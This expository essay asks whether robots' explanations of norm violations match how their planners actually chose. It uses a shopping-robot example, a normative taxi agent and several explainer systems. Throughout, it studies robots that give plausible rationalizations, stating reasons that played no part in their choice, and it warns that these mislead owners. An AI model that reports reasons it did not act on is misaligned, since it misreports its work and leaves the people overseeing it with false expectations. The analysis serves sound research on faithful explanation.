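# Checking whether a robot's explanation of a norm violation matches how its planner chose

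## What does it mean for a robot's explanation to be faithful?

Robots that fetch, deliver, drive or help around the house work under rules of conduct as well as task instructions. Researchers in human–robot interaction call these rules norms. An example is "do not leave the shop with unpaid goods". The planner is the part of the robot's software that uses the robot's goals, its norms and a model of the world to choose a course of action. Usually it can find one that satisfies every norm, but sometimes none exists and it has to choose one violation over another. People who see what the robot did may ask it why, and research groups have built systems that answer in ordinary English.

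A robot's explanation of a norm violation is faithful if the reasons it states are the ones that produced the choice in the planner's computation. This is hard to check because the listener has only the explanation and the behaviour, and an explanation can fit the behaviour perfectly while describing a computation that never took place.

### Two items and money for one

Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Justifications for Norm-related Agent Decisions*, work through a small case. A robot goes shopping for its owner, who wants a pair of glasses and a watch. The robot can afford either, but not both, and nothing physically prevents it from walking out with goods it has not paid for. Two norms apply: a theft rule against leaving with anything unpaid, and an errand rule to leave with everything the owner wants. Kasenberg and colleagues write both in a temporal logic, a formal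 language with operators for "always" (G) and "eventually" (F):

Theft rule: ⟨o⟩. G ¬(leave ∧ holding(o) ∧ ¬bought(o))

Errand rule: ⟨o⟩. F (leave ∧ holding(o))

The letter o stands for any item on sale, and the angle brackets mean that the planner counts violations item by item. Each item carried out unpaid violates the theft rule once, and each item left behind violates the errand rule once. Every norm also has a weight and a priority. The planner weighs norms of equal priority against each other by multiplying each norm's violation count by its weight and adding the results. When priorities differ, no number of violations of the lower-priority norm justifies a single violation of the higher-priority one. The theft rule has priority 1 and the errand rule priority 0, so their weights don't affect the choice. The planner compares theft counts first and turns to errand counts only when the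 theft counts are equal. The table lists the possible outcomes in this order, from best to worst.

| Plan | Theft rule (priority 1) | Errand rule (priority 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Buy one item, leave the other | 0 | 1 |
| Leave with nothing | 0 | 2 |
| Buy one item, take the other unpaid | 1 | 0 |
| Take one item unpaid, leave the other | 1 | 1 |
| Take both items unpaid | 2 | 0 |

The best plan is to buy one item, but the choice of which item is a tie. In the published dialogues, the robot bought the glasses. When the human asked why it had not left with everything, the robot said it could have, "but that would have broken more important rules". In reply to follow-up questions, it described the alternative (pick up both, pay only for the watch) and named the rule that plan would have broken. When asked why it bought the glasses, it said it could have avoided doing so without breaking more important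 rules, which is a fair report of a tie.

### Three planners, one outcome

In a variation on the shop example, invented here for illustration, three robots make the trip with the same money. Each buys the glasses and leaves without the watch, but their planners work differently.

Planner A is the published one. It scores every plan in the table against both rules and picks the best.

Planner B stores the same rules with the same priorities, but a filter deletes every plan that involves theft before planning starts. The remaining plans are buying the glasses, buying the watch and leaving with nothing, and B scores them on the errand rule alone.

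Planner C has the priorities reversed, with the errand above the ban on theft. Given the whole table, it would choose to buy one item and steal the other. But to save computing time, its programmers restricted it to plans that handle at most one item. Every such plan leaves something behind, so buying the glasses and pocketing them tie on the errand rule, and the theft rule breaks the tie in favour of paying.

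The owner now asks each robot why it came home without the watch, and each gives the same reply: "Taking it unpaid would have broken a more important rule."

The reply is entirely true of A. A scored plans that included taking the watch without paying, the theft rule counted against them, and that rule's higher priority decided the outcome. The reply is half true of B. The theft rule stopped B from taking the watch, but B made no comparison, and the words "more important" correspond to an entry in its files that the computation never read. The reply is false of C. Theft is the less important rule for C, and buying the glasses while stealing the watch would have ranked first if C had scored that plan. C left the watch because of the limit on items. The theft rule played a minor role by making C pay for the glasses, which makes the false reply harder to spot.

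### Plausible, justified, complete

The owner cannot tell the difference from the reply, because it is equally convincing from all three. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) define plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. They write about language software, and their example is a judge who reads a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the judge mistakes a plausible but unfaithful explanation for the program's actual reasoning, that may be the worst case, because there are legal consequences. They also argue that human ratings cannot measure faithfulness, because raters who already understood the model would not need the explanation, and raters who do not understand it can judge only how the explanation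 sounds.

Robotics researchers have since adopted the distinction. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) applies it to neural networks that drive cars. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) add that written reasoning can improve a robot's performance without reflecting how the robot chooses its action.

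A plausible explanation whose stated reasons did not produce the choice is a rationalization, and C's reply is one. In *Rationalization*, Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues (2017) deliberately built a system that rationalizes the moves of a program playing the arcade game Frogger. They recorded 12 people thinking aloud as they played, collected 225 pairs of actions and remarks, and wrote a grammar that generates similar remarks. They then trained a neural network to translate game states and moves into such sentences. Depending on the map, the network's sentence matched the right grammar rule in 69 to 80 percent of test cases. That score measures agreement with what a human player might have said at that point in the game. It does not measure whether the sentence reflects how the program picked its move, and Ehsan and colleagues acknowledge that their rationalizations need not represent the program's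 decision-making. They defend the approach because people accept such explanations from one another, non-experts find them easy to follow, and a system can produce them quickly. In a second experiment, participants compared robots that performed the same task identically and differed only in how they expressed themselves, and found the rationalizing robot's explanations more satisfying than the alternatives.

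Psychologists have long suspected people of the same habit. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) asked 52 passers-by to choose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. People chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most, yet nobody gave position as a reason, and virtually everyone denied it when the interviewers suggested it. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often report a cause that seems plausible in general, without having observed it at work in themselves, and are sometimes right by accident. More recent work disputes how widely this conclusion applies. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had people make 100 choices between homes or films and then state how much each of nine attributes had mattered. On average, the stated weights correlated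 at between 0.57 and 0.86 with the weights the researchers inferred from the choices, and the choosers did better than observers who had seen all the same choices. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects on philosophical grounds that the stocking study concerns the causes of a decision process, and so does not discredit introspection of the process itself. The mechanism that Nisbett and Wilson describe is nevertheless easy to build into a machine. For example, an explainer that always cites the theft rule would be right about A by accident and wrong about C.

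An explanation can justify an action without being faithful. The philosopher Donald Davidson pointed out, in a passage quoted in Speaks (2004), *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*, that someone can have a reason for an action and perform it, yet not act for that reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* distinguishes a normative reason, which counts in favour of an act, from a motivating reason, which guides the agent. C had a strong normative reason to leave the watch behind, because taking it would have been theft, but that reason did not guide C. Kasenberg and colleagues call their robot's answers justifications, and they assume that the robot has computed the best plan under its rules and carried it out. Under that assumption, one comparison both justifies and explains planner A's choice. The assumption fails for C, because a better plan existed by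 C's own ranking.

A faithful explanation does not have to be complete, either. Wachowiak, Celiktutan and colleagues note in *A Survey of Evaluation Methods and Metrics for Explanations in Human–Robot Interaction* that a robot may mention only a few of a plan's preconditions, actions and goals to avoid overloading the listener. A's reply is faithful even though it omits the option of leaving with nothing and the tie between the two items. An omission does harm when the missing part would change what the listener concludes. For example, C could truthfully report that its theft rule made it pay for the glasses, but an owner who heard only that would think the robot has priorities it does not have.

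### The world, the written rules and the computation

A robot's explanation can match the world, the planner's written rules or the planner's computation, and matching one does not guarantee that it matches the others. Some of the confusion about faithfulness comes from checking an explanation against the wrong one.

The reply "I had money for only one item" is true of the shop whichever robot gives it. For A and B it also describes part of the computation, because the budget is what rules out buying both items. The budget made no difference to C, which would still come home with one item if it had twice the money. Deliberately changing something, such as the budget, to see whether the choice changes is called an intervention. Checking the written rules is not always enough to test the reply about a more important rule. Anyone who can open C's files will see that the reply is false, because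 they rank the rules the other way. The same check on B finds nothing wrong, since B's files do rank theft higher, and only the computation shows that B never used the ranking.

Wachowiak and colleagues suggest that planners of this type largely avoid the problem, because an explanation can use the planner's own symbols and compare the costs of plans directly. The remaining difficulty is making the result understandable. They make an exception for planners that return suboptimal plans, which covers C but not B. B always finds the best plan, yet it never makes the comparison that its reply describes. An explanation that uses the planner's symbols will be about the right rules and objects, but it may still misdescribe how the planner combined them.

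Observing more behaviour might not help either. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that many tests of faithfulness assume that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. They leave the merits of this assumption for later discussion, but A and B are a counterexample. As long as a robot can leave a shop empty-handed, A will find a plan without theft and choose the best such plan, as B does. If they also break ties the same way, the two planners will choose the same plan in every such shop. Jacovi and Goldberg also ask for a graded notion of faithfulness instead of a yes-or-no verdict, and cases like B's half-true reply need one.

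An explanation takes two steps to get from the computation to the listener, and either can fail. The first turns the computation into a structured account of the choice, the alternative, the rules that each would break, and which of those rules ranks higher. The second turns that account into the sentence a person hears. Kasenberg and colleagues build the two steps separately, as content generation and surface generation. Their system works out the content after the event, from the planner's rules. C's reply fails at the first step, because the account behind it contains a comparison that never happened, and better wording could not fix that.

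Kasenberg and colleagues' own system has a small failure at the second link. Under the formal errand rule, the robot should leave with as many items as possible, so missing two items is worse than missing one. The English version is "I must leave the store while holding everything." A listener could infer that the rule is already broken once the watch is out of reach, and that buying the glasses gains nothing. Kasenberg and colleagues considered a wording closer to the count but rejected it as needlessly complex. Follow-up questions recover part of the lost information, because the robot's list of broken rules names the individual item left behind.

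### The case for insisting on it

All three robots behaved well in the shop, but the computation behind their behaviour still matters because of how people use explanations. Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2021) argue in *Explaining in Time* that a person who hears that a robot acted on a norm takes this as information about how the robot works, and forms expectations about what it would have done in other circumstances and what it will do next. If the norm is not one of the "genuine guides" inside the robot's architecture, those expectations have no basis, and citing the norm becomes "crass and manipulative". Their example is a robot that apologises for hurting someone and adds that it is just trying to help, when nothing in its software may represent helping.

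Planner C shows how an unfaithful explanation can harm the listener. Suppose the robot's reply about a more important rule reassures its owner, who then installs an update that lets the robot handle two items at once. On the next trip, the robot buys the glasses and takes the watch without paying.

Arnold and colleagues want norm-based explanations to describe accurately why an action occurred, not to excuse the robot. They worry that the language of justification invites rationalizing. They also accept that a person in a street or a hospital room cannot wait for an audit of the software, so they propose a short answer tied to the actual decision process, with more detail available on request.

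Ehsan and colleagues' results count against this to some extent, since people liked the rationalizations and a system can produce them quickly. Arnold and colleagues grant that predictability matters more than explanation in some joint tasks, and that a chess program does no harm by leaving its moves unexplained. Neither point applies well to a robot that has just broken a norm, because the person asking wants to know what the robot will prioritize next time. A satisfying answer with no connection to the planner gives them false confidence about that.

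Their criterion is less decisive for B. The theft rule guides B as firmly as a rule can, so B's robot may cite it without manipulation, but nothing in how B plans supports the claim about importance. The owner would discover this only if every way out of the shop meant carrying an unpaid item. A would then carry out as little as possible, while B would have no plan because all its options would have been deleted.

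## What can be read directly from the planner's own records?

The most direct way to check a robot's stated reason is to read its planner's trace, the record the planner made while choosing. A full trace would list the options the planner considered, the rules it applied, the scores it computed and the options it discarded. It would distinguish planner A from the other two shopping robots, because only A's trace would contain a score for buying the glasses and taking the watch without paying.

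Few planners keep such a full record. A typical search planner builds plans step by step and drops a partial plan, or branch, once it can no longer beat the best plan found so far. Storing dropped branches uses memory and doesn't help find a plan, so programs usually delete them. When two plans tie, the program may take the first in a list or pick at random, without recording the tie. The remaining record contains the winning plan and very little about its competitors. This is a problem for a contrastive explanation, which answers "why this and not that?", because half of the answer concerns a plan the robot did not carry out.

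Some methods have no search record. In answer set programming, a programmer writes rules, and a general-purpose solver finds sets of facts, called answer sets, that satisfy them. Cabalar, Fandinno and Muñiz (2020) point out in *A System for Explainable Answer Set Programming* that the program contains nothing about how the solver finds its answers. An explainer has to work from the rules and the finished answer set.

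### One answer set per action

Neufeld and van Berkel (2026), in *Normative Narrator*, use this method to constrain and explain a reinforcement learning agent, a program that learns from trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Their agent drives a taxi in a simulation they altered so that rain can turn into a hurricane. Two norms, which promote a value they call Duty, require a taxi with a passenger to be at the destination and, until it gets there, to head toward it. Two others, which promote Safety, require the taxi in an emergency to be at a safe place and, until it gets there, to head toward one.

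Whenever the taxi enters a new state, the module takes each available action and lists the facts that would hold if the taxi took it. It adds background knowledge and the norms, and the solver returns an answer set for that action, containing both the facts and the obligations in force. The module then counts violations:

Viol(a) = |{p : O(p) ∈ Ans(a) and p ∉ Ans(a)}| + |{p : F(p) ∈ Ans(a) and p ∈ Ans(a)}|

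Ans(a) is the answer set for action a, O(p) means that p is obligatory, and F(p) means that p is forbidden. The first term counts obligations the action leaves unfulfilled, and the second counts prohibitions it breaks. A filter keeps the actions with the lowest count, and the taxi can choose only among these. If several actions remain and all break a norm, an optional step compares the values behind the broken norms. In the example, Safety ranks above Duty.

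In the published case, a passenger asks a taxi to go east to a hotel during a hurricane, but the taxi goes west toward a shelter. The table shows the count for each direction, reconstructed from the norms in the paper.

| Obligation | West | East |
|---|---|---|
| Be at a safe place | broken | broken |
| Head toward safety | kept | broken |
| Be at the destination | broken | broken |
| Head toward the destination | broken | kept |
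| Violations | 3 | 3 |

The count is tied, so the choice depends on the values. The module prints the facts and obligations for each action, then a derivation in which each indented line gives the reason for the line above it. In this case, the taxi had to head toward safety because it was not yet safe, and it had to be safe because a hurricane counts as an emergency. The value comparison comes last: "east promotes Duty, but opposes Safety, and Safety > Duty; avoid east."

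This account of why the taxi could not go east is faithful because the same counts and ranking removed east from its options. Over 100 test runs, adding the module also lowered the share of passengers delivered from 98 percent to 55 percent, partly because the taxi sometimes waited at a safe place until time ran out. The average number of failures to head toward safety fell from 6.97 per run to zero, while failures to be at the destination rose from 2.66 to 6.24.

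The line "Safety > Duty" could still mislead a passenger. The module uses values only to break ties between violation counts, so an action that breaks one Safety norm passes the filter ahead of an action that breaks two Duty norms. A passenger reading the line would probably expect one Safety violation to outweigh any number of Duty violations, as priorities do in the shopping robot's planner.

### The missing permission

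The taxi's full set of norms also includes a permission not to be at the destination during an emergency. Neufeld and van Berkel report their delivery figures for the full set, but explain in a footnote that they discarded this permission for the explained example because removing it produces a conflict between Safety and Duty.

Restoring the permission changes the reason for going west. Both obligations about the destination lapse, which leaves one violation for west and two for east. The module can then choose west on the count alone, without weighing Safety against Duty. The taxi also breaks no duty to its passenger, because that duty is suspended. The printed explanation is therefore faithful for a taxi without the permission, but it would be a rationalization if the taxi from the delivery figures gave it. Neufeld and van Berkel disclose the change in a footnote, which a passenger would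 not see.

The derivation would not show the difference either. The module prints it with xclingo, a tool that Cabalar and colleagues designed to leave out conditions of the form "not p", because a full account of why a light stayed off would have to list every event that could have turned it on and did not happen. The taxi's obligation to be at its destination holds only if no permission overrides it, which is a condition of this form. The derivation shows that the taxi must be at its destination because it has a passenger, but omits the permission. Similarly, the taxi's home counts as a safe place only when there is no flood risk, and a derivation would leave out the flood risk unless a programmer had written it into the text.

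Programmers write all the English in these derivations as labels on the rules. When the labels are hand-written, xclingo leaves out any step without one. The logic guarantees that a rule applied, but a careless label can misdescribe the rule.

The derivation is also reconstructed after solving, so it is not a log of the solver's steps. The later version of the tool, which Cabalar and Muñiz (2023) describe in *Explanation Graphs for Stable Models of Labelled Logic Programs*, takes a finished answer set and runs a second program to find derivations for it. They prove that this program finds all the correct derivations and no incorrect ones, but there can be a great many. In their example, a signal passes along a row of n firing squads, and either of two riflemen in each squad can pass it on, so the same outcome has 2ⁿ derivations. This matters little for the taxi's filter, which uses only the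 final violation counts, but someone reading one printed derivation could mistake it for the only route to the result.

### Choosing among the permitted actions

The filter determines which actions the taxi may take. If several remain, the taxi picks the one with the highest learned value, an estimate of the total future reward from taking that action and then continuing as trained. In the hurricane only west remained, so the derivation fully explained the choice. On a clear day with no passenger, several directions might break no norm. The derivation would then show why each was allowed but not why the taxi took one over another, which would depend on values learned over two million training steps.

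Neufeld and van Berkel's module can also run in a mode that only punishes. During training, the taxi can take any action, and the module subtracts reward whenever the action is outside the permitted set. If the filter is then off at run time, the taxi chooses by learned value alone. The explainer accepts any state and action, so it could still print a derivation for such a taxi. The derivation might correctly list the norms the action broke, but it would not describe how the taxi chose.

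Neufeld (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, had already trained a program to play a version of Pac-Man this way. A theorem prover checked whether the norms forbade each action, and the program learned separate values for game score and compliance. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) describes the compliance value as the number of violations to expect from an action in a given state. A trace could record both values when the program chooses, which would be better than a derivation that played no part in the choice. But a single expected number of violations does not identify which norm the program was avoiding violating.

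Such a program may also choose an action for a reason that spans several steps. Neufeld and van Berkel note that agents sometimes learn to break a norm now to avoid more violations later. Explaining such a choice would require comparing whole courses of action over time. Their derivations currently compare actions one step at a time, and they leave the longer comparison to future work.

### Votes turned into phrases

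An older system comes closer to recording the choice itself. *WHY* (Korpan, Epstein and colleagues, 2017) explains the decisions of a robot navigator that chooses by voting. The navigator has a set of simple procedures called Advisors, each with one rationale, such as getting close to the target. A first group of Advisors can order or veto an action. If that does not settle the choice, each remaining Advisor scores every action from 0 to 10, and the navigator takes the action with the highest total, breaking ties at random.

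The planner chooses an action using its Advisors' scores, so a log of them would be a nearly complete trace. To turn the scores into a sentence, WHY measures each Advisor's support for the chosen action as the number of standard deviations by which its score for that action exceeds its average score. A result between 0.75 and 1.5 becomes "want", and a higher one becomes "really want", with matching phrases for opposition. WHY leaves out Advisors whose result lies between −0.75 and 0.75. The table shows the paper's worked example, in which the robot chooses action 4.

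| Advisor | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 | Action 4 | Relative support for action 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Get close to the target | 0 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 1.49 |
| Keep away from obstacles | 0 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 0.71 |
| Use well-travelled areas | 2 | 0 | 10 | 2 | −0.34 |
| Go somewhere unfamiliar | 3 | 10 | 1 | 0 | −0.78 |
| Total | 5 | 19 | 21 | 22 | |

The resulting explanation is that the robot moved forward because it wanted to get close to the target, although it did not want to go somewhere it had been. Both parts match the votes, but the explanation omits the Advisor for keeping away from obstacles, which also gave action 4 the full 10 points. WHY drops that Advisor because it scored two other actions nearly as high. Without its scores, actions 3 and 4 would tie at 12 points each and the robot would pick at random.

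Korpan and colleagues describe their phrasing of the numbers as ad hoc because they set the boundaries by inspecting thousands of decisions. Asking the robot how sure it is supplies some of the missing information. It replies that it is not sure, because its reasons conflict. Such conflict was common in simulation, where the Advisors disagreed in 67 percent of the 84,920 decisions they settled by scoring.

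Any explainer that works from a long trace has to leave out some steps, and how it does this can change the apparent reasons. Cabalar and Muñiz define two operations for shortening a derivation. Pruning cuts the links into or out of a step, while forgetting removes a step and joins its neighbours. Suppose that in a correct derivation a leads to b and b leads to c, and someone applies both operations to b. If forgetting comes first, the result shows c following directly from a, but if pruning comes first, a and c appear as unrelated facts.

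### Goals, beliefs and preferences

Another family of robots, called belief-desire-intention agents, chooses among stored plans according to each robot's beliefs and goals. Their programs already use terms that people use to explain their own actions. The review *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots* (2020) describes a log of all an agent's past mental states and actions, from which an explainer selects the relevant beliefs and goals.

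Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, generates such answers from the executed actions and a tree of goals and plans. The example agent wants coffee, which it can get from the kitchen with a staff card, from its colleague Ann's office if she is there, or from a shop if it pays. It fetches its own card and goes to the kitchen. The full answer to "why did you get your own card?" has six parts, including the belief that Ann was out and a preference for kitchen coffee over shop coffee. The answer to why it took its own card instead of a colleague's has only two of those parts: its own card was available, and the agent preferred to use it.

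A log can confirm the belief about the card if it stores what the agent believed at the time. The preference is harder to confirm because Winikoff's method infers it from the choice. If the agent passed over an available option, the explanation states that the agent valued it less. Suppose a robot borrowed a colleague's card without asking because its program picks among workable plans at random. The explanation would include a preference for the colleague's card that the program never computed. Winikoff's partial remedy is to let designers add explicit values to the tree. The tree also has a separate node type for choices made in a fixed order, and explanations of those choices contain no preferences.

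### True links, wrong purpose

Planners that string actions together offer another kind of record, the causal link, which connects two steps when the first produces a fact that the second needs and no step in between undoes it. Lindner and Olz (2022), in *Step-by-Step Task Plan Explanations Beyond Causal Links*, show how explanations built on correct links can go wrong. Their robot has to serve a coke from the fridge and also ensure that there is coke in the fridge. The fridge holds only one coke, so the robot serves it and then puts in another. Serving empties the fridge, and refilling requires an empty fridge, so a causal link connects the two steps. Explainers usually treat such links as purposes, so the explanation would be that the robot serves coke in order to refill the fridge later. If the explainer also skips the middle of the chain, the explanation becomes that serving coke achieves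 the goal of having coke in the fridge.

In their second case, a robot violates a norm by passing too close to someone and then says sorry. The planner's model does not make a violation a condition for saying sorry, because a robot can apologise needlessly. No causal link therefore connects the close pass to the apology, so an explainer that relies on causal links cannot give the close pass as the reason for the apology.

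Lindner and Olz propose a counterfactual test for whether a fact requires the robot's next step. It does if, had the fact been false, the robot could have reached its goal with only some of the steps after that one. By this test, an empty fridge requires refilling and a violation requires an apology. The problem is NP-complete, so in the worst case the computing time of every known method grows exponentially with the length of the plan. For a three-step plan on a real robot, the computation took 120 milliseconds.

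If the planner did not compute causal links, an explainer can infer them from the finished plan. Causal links and requirements show how the plan's steps depend on each other, but not which other plans the planner considered or why it rejected them.

### Robots with several modules

A robot may violate a norm because of an error outside its planner. For example, it may plan a polite approach but come too close because it misjudged where the person was. *HEXAR* (Love, Gebellí and colleagues, 2026) gives each module of a robot its own explainer and adds a selector that chooses which explainer to use. The paper tests this on a home-assistance robot with five modules, including planning, navigation and speech, in 20 situations with known causes. In two of them, the robot approached a person badly, once because of poor navigation and once because its estimate of the person's position was unstable.

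The study compared HEXAR with a single language model that read all the logs, and with a version that ran every explainer and merged the answers. Each method produced 180 explanations. HEXAR's included the true cause in 97 percent of cases, against 73 percent for the single model and 92 percent for the merged version. False statements appeared in 7 percent of HEXAR's explanations, 28 percent of the single model's and 32 percent of the merged version's. In one case, the robot failed to fetch a coffee because it was charging, which disables its navigation. The merged answer gave that cause but also reported a nonexistent mistake in the plan.

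HEXAR's selector picked the right explainer in 179 of 180 cases, but each situation had only one relevant module and the selector chose only one explainer. A norm violation can have two sources. For example, a faulty detector might hide an option, leaving the planner to pick the least bad of the rest. The planner's trace would accurately show how it chose among those options but omit the detector's fault.

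### What an outsider would need

An accident investigator can check an explanation only against what the robot stored. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) backs a proposal for an "ethical black box", similar to an aircraft's flight recorder, that would store the internal states of a robot's ethical reasoning. The draft standard that Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022) set out in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* would record less. It has one optional field for decisions, which holds a four-digit code and a free-text reason that may be left empty. The example entry reads "obstacle detected". Manufacturers can define extra fields, but the draft has none for rejected options, violation counts or the norms in force. When the memory is full, new records overwrite the oldest.

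Data flows only from the robot to the recorder, so recording cannot affect the robot's behaviour. The draft expresses the hope that the recorder will also help robots answer "Why did you just do that?", but it notes that a robot reading its own recorder would violate this one-way principle.

A broader standard, IEEE 7001, sets levels of transparency for different groups of people. Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021) describe the draft in *IEEE P7001*, and IEEE (2021) lists the final version as active. For accident investigators, level 3 of the draft requires a log of high-level decisions, and level 4 also requires the reasons for them. The IEEE Standards Association's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* describes a similar gap in driverless cars, where recorder data showed "only what went wrong, not why". Level 4 is harder to meet because it requires access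 to internal processes that a robot's software interface does not normally expose.

For ordinary users, level 3 requires a function that answers "why did you just do that?". In the draft, each group's levels are independent, so a robot can have this function without logging any reasons. The standard's definition of transparency does require honest information, which its drafters explain as neither false nor deceptive. But an investigator who has only the robot's answers cannot tell whether they are honest.

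Even a robot at level 4 might not store enough for an outsider to check its explanation. For the taxi, the outsider would need the available actions, the exact norms in force, the violation count for each action and the learned values of the actions that passed the filter. For planner C, the log would also have to include the limit on items, which is not a norm and which a programmer might not think of as a reason. The planner would have to write these entries while choosing. If the explainer fills in the reason field afterwards, the log only repeats the explanation.

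## Is an explanation faithful if it is worked out afterwards from the same rules?

Few planners keep a full trace, so many explainers work without one. They use the planner's rules and world model to work out what else the robot could have done, then compare those alternatives with what it did. Although the resulting explanation uses the planner's rules, it is faithful only if this second computation agrees with the original about what determined the choice.

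The shopping robot explains itself this way. Kasenberg and colleagues published its dialogues, and *Generating Explanations for Temporal Logic Planner Decisions* (Kasenberg, Thielstrom and Scheutz, 2020) gives the algorithm behind them. Arnold and colleagues describe the same algorithm and defend its answers as accurate accounts of how the robot decides.

### Finding the cheapest plan

The temporal logic of the robot's norms is called "violation enumeration language". Let vᵢ(τ) be the number of items for which plan τ breaks norm i, and let wᵢ be that norm's weight. The cost of the plan at priority level z is then

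C_z(τ) = Σ wᵢ · vᵢ(τ), summed over the norms with priority z.

The planner compares these costs from the highest priority level down. To find the lowest-cost plan, it turns each norm into a small state machine that tracks whether the robot has kept or broken the norm so far. It then pairs every state of the shop with every combination of these machines' states. Value iteration, a standard procedure, works out the lowest cost still attainable from each combined state, which covers every possible plan without scoring them one by one. The robot then takes the action that leads to the lowest cost.

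Each added norm multiplies the number of combined states, and Kasenberg and colleagues warn that the running time is exponential in the number of norms. In a conference poster for the same paper, Kasenberg, Thielstrom and Scheutz call the planner "impractical for nontrivial domains". Arnold and colleagues give no running times, but they say the robot stores its comparison after the first "why" question, so follow-up questions need no new planning.

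### Three steps to an answer

Suppose someone asks why a statement ψ is true of the robot's behaviour. The program proceeds as follows.

1. It checks whether ψ is true of what the robot did. If not, it corrects the premise. "Why didn't you buy anything?" gets the answer "I bought the glasses."
2. It sets the norms aside and looks for any plan that would make ψ false. If there is none, it reports an impossibility, as in "It was impossible for me to buy everything."
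3. Otherwise, it adds "not ψ" as a norm with a higher priority than all the others and plans again from the start. It compares the resulting plan with what the robot did.

The extra norm in step 3 outranks everything else, so the new plan always makes ψ false. Of the plans that do this, it best satisfies the robot's real norms. When the owner asks why the robot didn't leave with everything, the program finds the plan of buying one item and stealing the other, which breaks the theft rule once. Stealing both would also have answered the question, but comparing the robot's choice with that worse plan would have made the choice look better than necessary. Arnold and colleagues add that a listener with a different alternative in mind can ask about it next.

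An answer from step 2 is less informative. The robot cannot buy everything because it has too little money, but the program does not look for the cause of an impossibility, as Kasenberg and colleagues acknowledge. The answer therefore omits the budget, which is the only thing the owner could change.

### The answer that is missing

In step 3, the alternative could turn out worse than what the robot did, equally good, or better. The system has sentences only for "worse" and "equally good", because Kasenberg and colleagues assume that the robot acted optimally.

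Under that assumption, the method can reasonably be called faithful, because a planner that minimizes violations over all plans did reject the alternative for its violations. Arnold and colleagues say that the comparison "well approximates" the robot's actual reasoning. That description is fair, since value iteration computes values state by state and never compares two whole plans.

The program assumes optimality without checking it. It uses a list of norms, a model of the shop and the actions the robot took, but nothing from the original search. Planners A, B and C from the shop example all bought the glasses and left the watch, so an explainer that assumes the standard norms will give the same answer for all three. The table shows how the answer to "why didn't you leave with everything?" depends on what the explainer inspects.

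| What the explainer uses | A (compares all plans) | B (deletes theft plans first) | C (errand ranks above theft, one item at most) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed norms, full search | More important rules | More important rules | More important rules |
| Norms read from the planner's files, full search | More important rules | More important rules | The alternative is better, so there is no answer |
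| The planner's own norms and its own search | More important rules | Impossible | Impossible |

An explainer that reads the norms from the files can tell that, in C, something other than the norms decided what the robot did, because buying one item and stealing the other would have been better under C's real priorities. The same check does not distinguish B from A, because their files contain the same norms.

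Rerunning the planner's own search does separate them. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* describes such a tool, which compares a plan with the best alternative the underlying planner can generate, judged by duration and length. B and C cannot generate a plan in which the robot leaves with both items, so both would report that this is impossible, even though the robot could have walked out with both. The owner would need to know whether the real reason was a norm, as in B, or a programming shortcut, as in C.

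### "Why did you buy the glasses?"

For this question, step 3 finds the plan to buy the watch instead. The two purchases tie, so no norm explains why the robot chose the glasses.

The tie arises because each item left behind violates the errand rule by the same amount, so the rule cannot give the watch more weight to reflect that the owner wants it more. Arnold and colleagues say that the planner chooses arbitrarily among equally good actions. In practice, the choice depends on some detail of the program, such as which item comes first in a list, and a faithful answer would have to name that detail. In its published answer, the robot correctly denies having a norm-based reason but gives no other reason.

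Whether the listener learns about the tie can depend on how the question is worded. If the owner asks only why the robot came home without the watch, the program again finds the plan of buying the watch instead and reports a tie. It mentions the theft rule only when the owner asks about leaving with both items.

### What 89 readers rated

Kasenberg and colleagues tested the robot's answers on people recruited online. They had usable data from 89 participants, who each read five written dialogues. The researchers compared three versions of the robot's replies:

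- The full system described the alternative plan and the rules it would have broken, in ordinary English.
- A content baseline, written by hand, gave only a general statement such as "The alternative would have broken more important rules."
- A wording baseline had the same content as the full system but inserted the logical formulas almost unchanged.

After each dialogue, participants rated their agreement with three statements on a five-point scale: that they understood what the robot was trying to communicate, that they understood how it makes decisions, and that they trusted its ability to obey norms in a principled way.

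The full system scored higher than both baselines on communication (F(2,86) = 14.26, p < .001) and on understanding its decisions (F(2,86) = 16.82, p < .001). It also scored higher than the wording baseline on trust (p = .004), but its lead over the content baseline was not significant (p = .060). The two baselines did not differ significantly on any measure.

None of these ratings measured faithfulness. Participants saw only text, so they would have given the same ratings if planner C had produced the behaviour being explained. In their later paper, Kasenberg and colleagues caution against reading the study as support for the explanation algorithm, because the versions differed mainly in how they generated language.

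However, when the robot in the content baseline was asked why it bought the glasses, it replied that it did so "for no rule-related reason". This is the plainest statement of the tie in any of the three versions, but readers rated this version lower overall. The ratings cover whole dialogues, so they don't show what people thought of that sentence.

### Other ways of forcing a comparison

Several other explainers turn the question into a constraint and plan again. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) describes a general version, in which each question temporarily restricts the available plans but leaves the planner's model of the world unchanged. The systems differ in how they evaluate the resulting plan.

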